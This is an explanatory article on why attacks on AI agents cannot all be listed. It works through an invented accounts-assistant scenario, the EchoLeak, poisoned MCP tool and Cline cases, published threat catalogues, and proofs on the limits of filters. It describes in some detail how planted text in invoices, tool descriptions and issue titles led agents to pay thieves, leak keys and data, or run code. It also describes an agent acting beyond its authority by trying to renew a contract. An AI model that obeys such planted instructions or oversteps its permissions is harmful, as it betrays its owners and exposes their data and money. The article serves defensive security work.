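# Unanticipated attacks on AI agents: why they cannot all be listed, and how to limit the harm they do

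## How AI agents are manipulated

An AI agent is a language model that pursues a goal someone gave it by choosing actions and carrying them out with tools. A tool is any function the agent can call, such as reading a mailbox, running code or making a payment. Organisations use agents to answer customers, write software and process paperwork, and much of that work involves reading material that outsiders wrote. An outsider can sometimes use the wording of that material to make the agent act against its owner's interests, without stealing a password or breaking into a computer.

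Security researchers have studied such attacks since 2022. Developers have made the known ones much harder to carry out, but attackers keep finding others. They can do so because of how an agent works, particularly what text the model receives before it picks its next action.

### What an agent consists of

Guidance from the Australian Cyber Security Centre and American, British, Canadian and New Zealand agencies lists the parts of an agent as a language model, external tools, data sources, memory and planning workflows. Ordinary software, usually called the harness, joins these parts. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) describes the harness as the layer that connects the model to its instructions, context, tools and execution environment. The model only takes in text and produces text. When it produces a request to use a tool, the harness carries out the request.

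In *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, OpenAI engineer Michael Bolin (2026) describes the loop that the company's coding agent runs, and other agents work in much the same way. The harness first assembles a prompt containing standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools and the user's request. The model responds with either a final answer or a request to use a tool. If it requests a tool, the harness runs it, adds the result to the end of the prompt and sends the whole prompt back to the model. This can happen hundreds of times before the model gives a final answer. Each new prompt begins with an exact copy of the previous one, so whatever the agent reads early in a task remains in the prompt for every later decision, at least until the prompt grows too long and the harness replaces it with a shorter version.

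In an invented example, a company's accounts department uses an agent of this kind, called the accounts assistant. It reads 400 outside emails and invoices a day, has 12 tools, and can see 60,000 supplier and customer records. It can also make up to 40 payments a day, of up to $5,000 each, without anyone's approval.

A packaging supplier emails an invoice for $1,840. The harness sends the model the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and the task of processing new invoices. The model calls a tool to read the mailbox, and the harness appends the supplier's email to the prompt. The model calls another to open the attachment, and the harness appends the text of the invoice. Two more tool calls add the supplier's record and the matching purchase order. The amounts agree, so the model requests a payment of $1,840, which is under the limit and goes through. On its sixth and last pass,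 the model writes a short message saying it has paid the invoice. The supplier's email was in the prompt on five of the six passes.

OpenAI compares three ways of handling invoices. An employee notices odd details and asks someone about them. Conventional software applies fixed rules and stops when an invoice falls outside them. An agent can interpret the correspondence and adapt when something is missing, which makes it useful for invoices that arrive in many formats, often with wrong reference numbers. But this flexibility also allows the wording of a document to change what the agent does next.

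### One stream of text

By the end of the packaging job, the prompt contains text from both the company and a stranger. The stranger's text is untrusted content, which is anything the agent reads that someone other than its owner could have written or altered. A person would easily keep the two apart because they came from different sources, but the model receives both as a single sequence of tokens, the numbered fragments of text that language models process.

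Older software had a related problem and largely solved it. In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form field meant for something like a surname, and the database runs them. Programmers now use parameterised queries, which fix the command in advance so that the database can never treat the surname as part of it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, warns against expecting the same solution for prompt injection. A database handles instructions and data differently, but a language model only predicts the next token from all the text so far. It has no separate slot for data, so it has no equivalent of the parameterised query. He thinks it quite possible that nobody will ever fully fix the vulnerability.

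Developers mark which parts of a prompt come from the system, the user or a tool, and they train models to rank these sources. OpenAI's *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the company's order, from most to least trusted, as system, developer, user, tool. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the more trusted one, and a command that appears in a tool's output should carry no authority. After OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Mini on such conflicts, the model resisted planted instructions better, and its score on an internal test of developer instructions against user instructions rose from 0.83 to 0.95. Its score on system instructions against developer instructions stayed at 0.86. The ranking is therefore a learned tendency with exceptions, and the model itself must still judge which text to obey.

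In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined how several models judge where text comes from. They wrapped identical passages of web text in different source labels and trained a simple classifier to recognise, from a model's internal activity, which label a passage carried. Then they gave the models text that sounded like a user but was labelled as tool output. If the models had relied on the label, the classifier should have identified the text as tool output, but in three of them it put the probability of "user" at between 79% and 88%. The models were relying more on how the text sounded than on where it came from.

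The measured confusion also correlated with behaviour. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the attack success rate (the share of attempts that achieve the attacker's aim) was 2% where confusion was lowest and 70% where it was highest. Ye and colleagues also have more direct evidence from a separate attack. When they reworded its text to keep the meaning but remove the imitated style, the success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

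A model might ignore a planted command because it recognises the surrounding page as outside material, so the wording of the command would not matter. Or it might ignore the command because the wording resembles attacks from the model's training, in which case a sufficiently unfamiliar attack may get through. Ye and colleagues believe that current defences rely mostly on this resemblance. If they are right, a good record against known attacks is weak evidence that these defences will stop new ones.

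### Jailbreaking and injection

People often confuse "jailbreaking" with "prompt injection", as the software developer Simon Willison (2024) has complained. The two differ in who attacks whom. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, classes jailbreaking among direct attacks, in which the attacker is the system's main user and wants it to do something its makers forbade. In an indirect attack, the attacker alters a document or web page that the system will later read, and may have no access to the system itself.

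A clerk who persuades a company's AI accounts assistant to write an abusive letter to a late payer is jailbreaking it. A stranger can instead use indirect prompt injection, which means placing instructions in content the agent will read, such as an emailed invoice, so that it acts for the attacker. The clerk knows about the jailbreak, but everyone at the company is a victim of the injection, and quite possibly nobody is watching when it happens.

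Willison (2022) popularised the name "prompt injection" in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, which discussed demonstrations in which text submitted for translation overrode the instruction to translate it. At the time, most people assumed that the attacker would be the one typing. Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023), in *Not what you've signed up for*, gave an early account of the indirect form, in which the prompt comes from somebody other than the user. They described how an attacker could leave the prompt on a page that a search will retrieve, email it to someone whose assistant reads the mail, trick users into pasting it themselves, or hide it in an image or behind a smaller first instruction.

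To test the idea, the researchers attacked Bing Chat, then Microsoft's search chatbot, and mock applications they had built on OpenAI's models. One mock assistant with access to email read a planted message, looked up the owner's contacts and forwarded the message to them. Another copied planted text into its long-term memory, and after a reset it fell under the attacker's control again as soon as it read its old notes. Material that Bing Chat would have filtered out in the chat window got through when it came from a web page. When the attackers supplied only a goal, such as getting the user to follow a link, the model generated its own persuasive tactics.

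These demonstrations were done on 2023 systems, mostly with prepared content, and they showed what was possible rather than how often it would work. Greshake and colleagues' classification of the threats has lasted better. They sorted the threats by the harm done, because they expected techniques to change, and they stated that their examples were not exhaustive.

### The parts of an attack

An attack path is one complete route to harm. It consists of entry (where the attacker's content comes in), persuasion (how that content sways the agent) and effect (what the agent then does). OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) makes a similar division, borrowed from older security practice, between a source (some way to influence the system) and a sink (a capability that becomes dangerous in the wrong context). An attacker needs both a source and a sink, and uses persuasion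 to connect them.

The next email in the accounts assistant's queue also has an invoice attached, this time for $4,800. The visible page looks ordinary, but the sender has added instructions for an AI system about where to send the money. A person would not notice this text, but the software extracts it along with everything else.

As before, the harness reads the mailbox, opens the attachment and appends all of its text to the prompt, which is the entry. From then on, the prompt contains both the company's instructions and the attacker's each time the model chooses an action. The model may well disregard the attacker's instructions, as current models often do, and flag the invoice or leave it unpaid. If it follows them, persuasion has succeeded and the assistant is now a compromised agent, one that acts on an attacker's instructions. It requests a payment of $4,800 to the attacker's account.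 The payment system receives a properly formed request from an authorised agent for an amount under $5,000, and pays. The assistant then reports that it has processed the invoice.

The company might have prepared for this exact attack by training the model on hidden text in invoices, or by stripping such text out before the model sees it. But any of the attack's three parts can take a form the company did not foresee.

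Besides email, any tool that returns text is a possible way in, including tools that nobody thinks of as dangerous. In one scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, an attacker compromises a low-risk tool that an organisation has connected to its procurement agent, and from there changes contracts and approves payments. For the accounts assistant, the overlooked way in might be the comments field of a supplier record, if suppliers can fill it in themselves.

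According to OpenAI, early attacks could be as simple as a direct order on a public web page. It says the most effective recent ones are more like the tricks con artists use on people, with a plausible business reason and a claim that somebody has authorised the request. One such email, which outside researchers reported in 2025, worked half the time in testing. Detecting this kind of attack is about as hard as detecting a lie, and the agent often lacks the background information that would expose it. OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections*, a page of advice for ordinary users, warns that owners can make an agent easier to mislead by telling it to go through all their email and do whatever is needed, which is close to the accounts assistant's job.

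An attack can work without giving the agent any instructions. In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents*, Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026) instead planted false facts in a form that models mistook for trustworthy records. For example, an email could appear to come from a colleague when the mail system had recorded a different sender. The agent continues the task its owner set, but relies on the attacker's facts. Against leading defences, planted instructions succeeded between 0.0% and 0.7% of the time, and planted facts up to 50% of the time, though the researchers assumed that the attacker knew how the agent's data was laid out. The defences worked well against the attack they were designed for but did little against a closely related attack. In August 2026, Willison noted a further variant, in which a coding agent ran harmful code because of the files around it,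 without following any malicious instruction.

The effect is perhaps the hardest part to foresee, because steps that are each allowed can together cause harm. OpenAI gives an example that involves no attacker. An invoice agent finds that a document-signing subscription is about to lapse and tries to renew it so that it can keep processing invoices. The vendor and the amount are both permitted, but the agent has no authority to enter into a contract. An attacker can look for combinations like this. In the accounts assistant's case, the obvious target is the money, but an attacker could also get the assistant to send some of those 60,000 records to an outside address, which the payment limit would not prevent.

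Agents do not obey every stranger who writes to them. In a public challenge that Willison reported in June 2026, people made about 6,000 attempts by email to extract a secret from one assistant, and all failed. He took this as a sign that training had made these attacks much harder, though he still would not build a system in which one successful attack could do irreversible damage. The accounts assistant is such a system, since a payment to a thief may be impossible to recover. Its owner can list the attacks it knows about, test for them, and train staff and software against them, but it also has to deal with attacks it has not thought of.

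## Listing the ways an agent can be manipulated

Security teams usually start with a threat model, a written account of who might attack a system, how, and what would stop them. Engineers wrote these for ordinary software long before agents existed. For an agent, OpenAI recommends tracing the path from untrusted content to a harmful action, then identifying the independent limit that would contain the damage if the agent were manipulated.

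### Building a threat model

The first step is to list every source of text that reaches the model. The accounts assistant seems to have five: incoming emails, their attachments, supplier and customer records, purchase orders, and web pages it looks up to check a supplier's details.

For each source, the team then lists everyone who could write to it, which is often more people than normally do. Supplier records look internal, but at this company suppliers fill in the comments field themselves. Reputable businesses belong on the list too, including the company's own hosting provider, which a team worried only about criminals would overlook. In December 2026, The Hacker News' *Alibaba Cloud Got Caught Prompt-Injecting AI Agents* (2026) reported that the Chinese hosting company had been prompting agents to provide local data and their operating instructions. Alibaba Cloud described the prompts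 as part of its measures against abuse and said it would stop.

The next job is to trace each source to the actions it could influence. Because all five share one prompt, each could influence any later tool call, so it is more useful to ask what the worst call would be and what currently stands in the way. The team's record might look like this:

| Source of text | Who could write to it | Worst likely action | What limits it now |
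|---|---|---|---|
| Emails | Anyone who has the address | Sending customer records to an outsider | Nothing |
| Attachments | Anyone who has the address | Paying a thief | $5,000 per payment |
| Supplier and customer records | Staff, and suppliers through the comments field | Changing the bank details used for later payments | Nothing |
| Purchase orders | Purchasing staff, and suppliers who propose changes | Paying an inflated invoice | $5,000 per payment |
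| Web pages | The site's owner, and anyone who can post on it | Accepting a false supplier as genuine | Nothing |

OpenAI also recommends that the team record who is responsible for each limit and which changes should trigger a new review. It suggests modelling an agent's components separately before the whole system, starting with its credentials, the computer it runs on, the points where software approves or refuses its requests, and its tools.

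Even this small exercise turned up three rows with no limit, but each row stands for many attack paths. Suppose an attacker's text enters through one of the five sources and the agent then makes three tool calls, each to any of its 12 tools. The order matters and tools can repeat, so there are 5 × 12 × 12 × 12 = 8,640 possible paths. One person spending ten minutes on each would need 36 forty-hour weeks to look at them all. The routine packaging invoice took five tool calls, which allows more than 1.2 million paths.

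Most of these paths are harmless or pointless, such as looking up the same purchase order three times, but nobody can tell which ones matter without checking them. The count also leaves out the attacker's choice of wording.

### Three published lists

Several organisations publish categories of attack that a team can use to check its own list. OWASP, a non-profit best known for its ranking of common web security flaws, released the *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* in December 2025. The ten categories are goal hijacking, tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, supply-chain vulnerabilities, unexpected code execution, memory and context poisoning, insecure communication between agents, cascading failures, exploitation of people's trust in agents, and rogue agents. The project's leaders, Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), write that they designed the entries in response to incidents,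 and they name an example for six of the ten. This short list is a good place to start because it contains failures that experts already consider important, but it mostly covers problems that have already occurred.

MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, maintains a much more detailed catalogue called ATLAS. It breaks attacks on AI systems into tactics, which are the attacker's aims at each stage, and techniques, which are ways of achieving them. According to Vectra AI's *MITRE ATLAS explained*, ATLAS had 16 tactics and 84 techniques in November 2025, along with defensive measures and case studies. MITRE ATLAS's *Updates* (2025) lists techniques for attacking agents, including poisoning an agent's memory, discovering which tools it has, and using those tools to steal data. Defenders can use these entries to describe an attack step by step and compare it with others. MITRE (2026)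 has also started turning entries into practice attacks that defenders can run, beginning with prompt injection against company chatbots.

OpenAI's enterprise guide of August 2026 lists eight classes: prompt injection, tool misuse and excessive agency, identity and delegation abuse, supply-chain compromise, context and memory poisoning, sensitive-data disclosure, runaway or cascading execution, and tampering with controls and audit records. They overlap heavily with OWASP's, and OpenAI calls them illustrative. Their main advantage is that each comes with something to check. For prompt injection, a team should confirm that untrusted content cannot authorise a sensitive action, and for memory poisoning, that stored text cannot silently redirect such an action. The team can run these checks without predicting the attacker's wording.

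The technology consultancy Thoughtworks (2026) has found that teams without a shared vocabulary often overlook security risks or treat them as a box-ticking exercise. But a list of categories can also lead to box-ticking. The accounts team could test the assistant with hidden text in an invoice, tick off "prompt injection", and never think to test the comments field, which belongs to the same category. No published list can mention that field, because it exists only in this company's system. The categories also describe parts of attacks, but an attacker needs a complete path, which can involve several categories.

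### What defenders missed

#### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security found a flaw they named EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions using their emails and files. To steal data, an attacker only had to send an employee an email. If the employee later asked Copilot a question that caused it to retrieve that email, Copilot could include confidential information in its answer in a form that sent the information to the attacker, even if the employee didn't click on anything.

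Microsoft had anticipated this general kind of attack. Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, describe three defences that the researchers had to get past:

- A classifier screened incoming text for prompt injection. It missed the email because the instructions read like an ordinary business request to a human recipient.
- A filter removed links to outside websites from Copilot's answers. It missed links written in a less common notation.
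- The browser would load images only from approved addresses. One approved address belonged to a Microsoft Teams service that would fetch material from other sites on request, so it could pass the data on.

The image mattered because browsers load images automatically. An image's web address can contain data, and requesting the image sends that data to whoever runs the site.

Reddy and Gujral match the steps of the attack to several categories in OWASP's older list for language models, including prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling and disclosure of sensitive information. The defenders could have had all of these on their list and still missed the path. Willison (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability*, called the attack an extended variant of ones already seen in a dozen products. Nobody at Microsoft seems to have foreseen that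 these gaps could be combined, or that one of the company's trusted services would complete the path.

The case also shows a weakness in the accounts team's method. Copilot could not send emails on its own, but it could release the data without a tool, just by displaying its answer. A team that traces text only as far as the agent's list of tools would miss this, so the threat model should also include the screen where the accounts assistant reports its work.

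EchoLeak showed that an outsider could steal data from a widely used product. Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and said it had no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

#### Poisoned tool descriptions

Many agents connect to outside tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard. A program called an MCP server offers one or more tools and supplies a description of each, which goes into the agent's prompt. *MCP Security Notification* (April 2025), from the security company Invariant Labs, pointed out that whoever writes a tool's description therefore writes part of the agent's prompt.

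Its researchers tried this on Cursor, a coding agent. They connected a tool that supposedly added two numbers but whose description also contained instructions for the model to read private files and pass their contents along with the numbers. Cursor sent the tool's server a configuration file and the private keys used to log in to other computers.

Cursor asked the user for permission before running the tool, but the confirmation box showed a simplified name and left out the stolen key that the agent was about to send. Cursor's designers, like those of other MCP software at the time, had assumed that tool descriptions were trustworthy. They had guarded against a tool running without permission but had not considered that its description could mislead the agent before anyone used the tool.

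In another experiment, Invariant Labs connected Cursor to a malicious server and a trusted one that could send email. The malicious server's description of its tool for adding numbers included false instructions about the email tool. Cursor then sent every email to the attacker, even when the user named a different recipient. The attacker's tool never had to run, so a log of tool calls would contain only calls to the trusted service. The researchers also noted that a server can change a tool's description after the user has approved it.

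These were demonstrations with prepared tools, and the notification reports no victims. Criminals have since started using the same method. Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tool Repositories* reported in July 2026 that the security company ESET had found thousands of malicious AI tools in public collections, and tens of thousands of suspicious ones. These figures count the tools available and don't show how many organisations installed one or what they lost.

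For the accounts assistant, tool descriptions are a sixth source of text. They were in the prompt from the start, but a team listing what the agent "reads" could easily miss them.

#### Cline

In the third case, an outsider carried out a real attack rather than a demonstration. Cline is an open-source coding agent with millions of installations. On December 21, 2025, its developers set up a separate agent, running on Anthropic's Claude, to sort the bug reports and requests that users post on the code-hosting site GitHub. Anyone with a GitHub account could post there, and the agent could run commands on its host machine.

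The developers had restricted the sorting agent in some sensible ways. According to Cline's *Post-mortem* (2026), the agent could read the project's code but not change it, and it ran on a temporary machine. The credentials for publishing new versions of Cline were in a separate automated nightly job.

The developers had overlooked the cache of reusable files that GitHub keeps for each project. Any of the project's automated jobs can use this cache, even one that nobody set up to do so. An attacker could post a report whose title caused the sorting agent to run the attacker's code. That code could then push the legitimate files out of the cache and put altered ones in their place. When the nightly job loaded the altered files, it would also run the attacker's code, which could then reach the publishing credentials. Those credentials also worked for the main release, because the publishing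 sites did not distinguish between nightly and ordinary versions.

Khan, the security researcher who found the flaw, tested the first step on a copy of the project, and the agent ran the planted command in every attempt (*Clinejection*, 2026). He reported the problem to Cline on January 1 and tried several more times to reach the company, but nobody acted until he published his findings on February 9. Cline then removed the sorting agent within 30 minutes. It also replaced its credentials, but for npm, the site that distributes its command-line program, it deleted the wrong one and left the exposed one active.

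On February 17, someone used that credential to publish an altered version, which stayed up for about eight hours. LWN's *A GitHub Issue Title Compromised 4,000 Developer Machines* (2026) cites an estimate of about 4,000 downloads. The altered version installed OpenClaw, a legitimate open-source agent, without the user's consent. Cline found no malicious code and no stolen user data. The harm was slight mainly because the intruder chose to install something harmless, when the same access would have allowed a much more damaging update.

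Khan calls the sorting agent the most obvious way for the intruder to have got the credential, but says he cannot be sure. The timing fits, since *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent* lists a series of test reports that an outsider opened and closed on January 31, and Khan found signs of a poisoned cache in nightly jobs that failed between that day and February 3.

Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) and Khan agree that none of the techniques was new. Researchers had already documented prompt injection, cache poisoning and the theft of publishing credentials, and one security company had publicly described almost exactly the mistake Cline made when it set up its sorting agent. A thorough list of categories would have contained every part of the attack, but to find how the parts could be combined, someone also had to know that two seemingly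 unrelated jobs shared a cache.

### What attackers are doing now

Much of what is publicly known about sophisticated attacks comes from researchers, who have reasons to look for impressive ones. The attacks found in surveys of the open web are rather different.

For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya, Zhang and a colleague searched 1.2 billion web addresses for 3,963 phrases typical of prompt injection, added results from two services that scan the internet, and checked the matches. They confirmed about 15,400 injections. Around 70% were in parts of a page that browsers never display. Many had little to do with theft. Roughly 4,000 were meant to protect a site's content from AI systems, 3,000 to expose automated visitors, and 1,500 to improve somebody's reputation.

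The researchers then tested 100 of these injections on 13 models by asking each model to summarise the pages. The models followed the injected instruction 3.9% of the time when they received a page as plain text, and 1.1% of the time when they received its underlying code. The code contains clues that somebody has hidden the text, and converting the page to plain text removes them. Small models were the most vulnerable, following the instruction 8% of the time on plain text. In six cases, a model pointed out the malicious instruction and followed it anyway.

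These figures cover only summaries, so they do not measure how often an agent with tools would do something harmful. They do raise a question about hidden text for the accounts team, whose software extracts the text of each invoice and passes it on without marking which parts were visible.

Google published the results of a similar scan in April 2026. Google found mostly pranks, attempts to promote businesses, and messages meant to keep AI systems away. The few attempts at data theft were crude, and Google did not see significant use of the more advanced methods that researchers had published in 2025. However, the number of malicious injections rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026.

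Both scans searched for known phrases, so, like a list of known attacks, they miss attacks that don't resemble earlier ones. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of their cases and that 99% of the injections directly told the model to abandon its task. Some of that uniformity probably comes from the search method. An email like the one in EchoLeak, written as a normal business request, would match few if any of those phrases, and a crawl of public websites would not include it. The scans are good evidence that crude attempts are common, but they don't show that careful ones are rare.

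Other reports suggest that the market is becoming more professional. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* quotes researchers at the security company Forcepoint, who found the same templates on several websites, which they took as a sign of organised tooling. *Proofpoint flags underground AI prompt injection tools* (Tarre, July 2026) reported that criminals on closed forums had moved from discussing these attacks to selling tools for them. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the injections come in PDFs, emails, web pages and calendar invitations, and access costs $150 a month. At that price, one successful $4,800 invoice would pay for more than two and a half years of access.

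### How a list goes out of date

A threat model describes an agent as it was when someone wrote the model. Gavish (2026) says in *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* that indirect prompt injection is not a problem one can solve and move on from, partly because agents keep becoming more automated and reading new kinds of content.

The most ordinary change is a new connector, the software that links an agent to an outside service. Suppose the company connects the accounts assistant to a delivery firm so that it can confirm that goods have arrived. The assistant now has six sources of text and 13 tools, and the number of three-step paths rises from 8,640 to 13,182, an increase of more than half. A connector can also change after the company has approved it. OpenAI warns that an update may let a read-only connector change data, and recommends blocking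 any such new action until someone has reviewed it.

Memory allows an attack to begin in one task and finish in another. A supplier's email on Monday might lead the assistant to save a note saying that the supplier has new bank details. On Thursday the assistant reads that note while handling a genuine invoice and pays the wrong account. If the team examines only Thursday's task, it will find a genuine invoice and a note written by the company's own assistant. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) lists poisoned memory among four ways that research teams broke agents within ten days in July.

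A second agent adds to both problems. If the company adds a purchasing agent with 12 tools of its own, and the two agents can pass work to each other, they have 24 tools between them and 5 × 24 × 24 × 24 = 69,120 three-step paths, eight times as many as before. The agents may also trust each other's messages more than they should. In the procurement scenario from the Australian Cyber Security Centre, the owner had checked the agent's permissions only when first deploying it, and other agents had gradually come to rely on its output. One compromised tool therefore affected much more than the original review had considered. The records also listed the attacker's actions under a trusted agent's name, which delayed detection.

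An organisation's list can go out of date even when the organisation changes nothing. Until November 2025, GitHub cleared overfull caches only once every 24 hours. It then began clearing them immediately. Khan explains that this made it much easier to replace a project's files with poisoned ones. Cline set up its sorting agent a month later. A threat model based on the older behaviour would have underestimated the danger, and Cline's developers would have had to follow the details of GitHub's storage policy to realise this.

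Published catalogues also lag behind known attacks. MITRE worked with the agent security company Zenity on the 14 agent techniques it added to its ATLAS catalogue in October 2025. It added an entry for publishing a poisoned agent tool in February 2026, ten months after Invariant Labs had described how such tools work.

### What a list is still good for

An incomplete list can still stop a lot of attacks. Most of the injections researchers have found on the web reuse a small number of templates, and an agent should not fall for them. A list also gives the team something to test, makes clear who is responsible for each limit, and reveals gaps, such as the three rows in the accounts team's table where nothing blocked the attack. If Cline's developers had asked who could write to the sorting agent's prompt and what the agent could run, they would have found the most dangerous part of their design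 without knowing anything about caches.

Writing out the paths can also show which steps they share. MITRE (2026) mapped attacks on OpenClaw to the techniques in ATLAS and looked for "chokepoints", its term for techniques that attackers repeatedly rely on. The accounts team can do something similar with its 12 tools. The three that make payments, send emails and edit supplier records can obviously do serious harm. EchoLeak is a reason to include the tool that looks up web pages as well, since a request for a page can carry data out in the address.

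Of the 8,640 three-step paths, 6,080 use at least one of these four tools. The team could never examine all 6,080, let alone every way of wording the attacks, but it can examine four tools and the screen that shows the assistant's answers. Its list of exits might also have a gap, as Microsoft's did, but that list is far shorter than a list of attacks. It also changes only when the company or a supplier changes the system, whereas an attacker can invent new wording at any time.

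## Whether a complete list is possible

The accounts team had too little time to examine every attack path. With a bigger budget, or an AI system to do the listing, it might still hope to finish. People make three separate claims about why it would fail even then, and often confuse them: the list would be too long to write, no program could recognise everything that belongs on it, and a filter that could do so would need too much computing or block too much business. Arithmetic is enough to settle the first claim. The proofs of the other two depend on assumptions that a real agent may not meet.

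### The length of the list

A language model's vocabulary might contain 100,000 tokens. A message of 100 tokens, about one paragraph, has 100,000^100 = 10^500 possible forms. Nearly all of these are gibberish, but even if only one in 10^400 were a working attack, there would still be 10^100 attacks of that length, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe.

A program can recognise the members of a set without having a list of them, though. There are infinitely many even numbers, and a program can identify any of them by its last digit. So although infinitely many possible wordings make a complete list of forbidden ones impossible, a clever rule could still recognise them. David C advises developers to be wary specifically of filters that block known bad phrases, since an attacker can rephrase an attack in infinitely many ways.

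For some attacks, no rule about wording could work, because a legitimate message can contain the same words. For example, a supplier might truthfully email the accounts assistant that it has changed banks and that the finance director has approved the new details. A thief could send an identical email.

*AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections* (Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian, 2026) gives a short proof that an agent cannot avoid both kinds of error when it cannot tell an attack from a genuine request. Suppose an email asks the agent for payment, and the agent has exactly the same evidence whether the sender is a thief or a genuine supplier. It must then pay with the same probability, p, in both cases. It wrongly pays the thief with probability p and wrongly refuses the supplier with probability 1 − p, so the two error rates always add up to 1. An agent that pays only 1% of the thieves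 who send this email will refuse 99% of the genuine suppliers who send it.

The proof assumes that such a pair of situations exists, which depends on what the agent can verify. If a clerk phones the supplier on a number already on file, the evidence is no longer the same in both situations, and the theorem no longer applies. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian expect the problem to become more common as agents work with less supervision, because no set of checks covers every story an attacker could invent.

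### Recognising an attack by its meaning

In *LLM Censorship*, Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues (2023) asked whether a filter could judge text by its meaning. They started from Rice's theorem, a 1953 result that no computer program can correctly answer a given question about the behaviour of every program, unless the answer is the same for all programs.

No checker can tell, for every program, whether it will ever send out the company's customer records. If one could, we could take any program Q and write a new program that runs Q somewhere it can do no harm and then sends out the records. The new program sends out the records only if Q finishes, so the checker could tell us whether any program finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this. Since an email can contain code or step-by-step instructions, a perfect filter for harmful meaning would have to solve the same problem.

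The argument applies only to programs with unlimited time and memory. Glukhov and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem "does not technically apply" to real systems, whose time and memory are limited. The accounts assistant's prompt has a maximum length, and its harness can stop it after 50 tool calls, so every job ends. The company could run a copy of the assistant on each email with fake tools and watch what it does, although this would be expensive and someone would still have to judge whether each payment was right. Rice's theorem also allows a checker that rejects every email it cannot show to be harmless, if the company accepts that some harmless emails will be rejected.

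Glukhov and colleagues therefore added a proof for outputs of limited length. It assumes that the model can apply any reversible transformation, such as a cipher, to its output, and that the recipient may know how to reverse it when the filter does not. Suppose the filter permits "Your delivery is due on Tuesday" and forbids a message containing a customer's bank details. An attacker could have the model use the delivery message as code for the bank details. A filter that judges by meaning must then forbid the delivery message too, and the same applies to every other permitted message, so the filter has to permit everything or nothing.

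Models in 2023 often made mistakes with ciphers, but a tool that runs code removes that obstacle. A more lasting limitation is that the recipient must be able to decode the message. A thief can decode stolen records, but the payment system doesn't decode the account numbers it receives. This proof is therefore a reason to worry about the accounts assistant leaking data in its messages, but it has little bearing on payments.

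Glukhov and colleagues also describe "mosaic prompts", which assemble something harmful from permitted parts. For example, someone who wants to secretly record a victim's typing can ask for an email inviting the recipient to download an attachment, a function that saves keystrokes to a file, and a function that emails a file. Each request has innocent uses, and if they come in separate conversations, a filter that examines one text at a time never checks them together.

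A secret can leak even through a filter that permits only two outputs. If the accounts assistant could reply to outsiders only with "received" or "not received", an attacker who controlled which reply it sent could learn an eight-digit account number from 27 emails. This is because 27 yes-or-no answers can distinguish about 134 million possibilities. In practice, somebody might notice 27 odd emails. A mosaic attack also works only if the attacker knows how to fit the pieces together.

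### Training the behaviour away

Developers could instead try to train a model that no wording would sway. In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) examined how far this can go. They treat a model as a mixture of a badly behaved part, P₋, and a well-behaved part, P₊:

P = αP₋ + (1 − α)P₊

The weight α is the share of the bad part before anyone has given the model a prompt. Training can make α tiny. But if α is above zero and the two parts are different enough, Wolf and colleagues prove that some prompt will bring out the bad behaviour, and that it needs no more than about this many sentences:

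(1/β) × (ln(1/α) + ln(1/ε) + ln 4)

Here β measures how clearly a single sentence from the bad part differs from what the good part would produce. The model's behaviour has a score from −1 to +1, and ε is how close that score must come to the bad part's score.

The proof relies on how a model adapts to the text it has already read. Each sentence typical of the bad part multiplies that part's odds by about e^β, so even a tiny starting weight α grows quickly. With α at one in a billion, β at 5 and ε at 0.01, six sentences are enough. If further training makes α a thousand times smaller, the attacker needs seven.

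Wolf and colleagues tried this on the chat version of Meta's Llama 2 model. They trained a copy to be disagreeable, as a stand-in for the bad part, and fed the copy's sentences to the original. The original became disagreeable after roughly three sentences, and a protective opening prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

The theorem assumes that a model is a mixture of two parts, but nobody can extract them from a real model to check this. It also doesn't cover behaviour that has no chance of occurring. Its prompts consist of text typical of the bad part, so a filter might well catch them. Wolf and colleagues suggest that limiting the length of prompts could help in theory, but a limit short enough to block six sentences would also block most business emails.

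### What a filter would cost

Filters are usually much faster and cheaper than the models they protect, because companies would rather not pay for a second large model to read every email. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some models this difference in speed makes it impossible to filter prompts. The proof uses a time-lock puzzle, which is quick to make but slow to solve.

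To make a time-lock puzzle, an attacker multiplies two large prime numbers to get n and picks another number, r. The solution is the remainder after squaring r a total of t times and dividing by n. Anyone who doesn't know the primes must do the squarings one after another, so extra computers don't help. The attacker knows the primes and can take a shortcut.

With n = 3 × 11 = 33, r = 2 and t = 5, the five squarings leave remainders of 4, 16, 25, 31 and 4, and the last is the answer, the remainder of 2^32 divided by 33. Someone who knows the primes can subtract (3 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 20 from the exponent and compute 2^12 = 4,096 instead, which also leaves 4. This saves little with such small numbers, but when t is a billion, the shortcut replaces a billion squarings with a short calculation.

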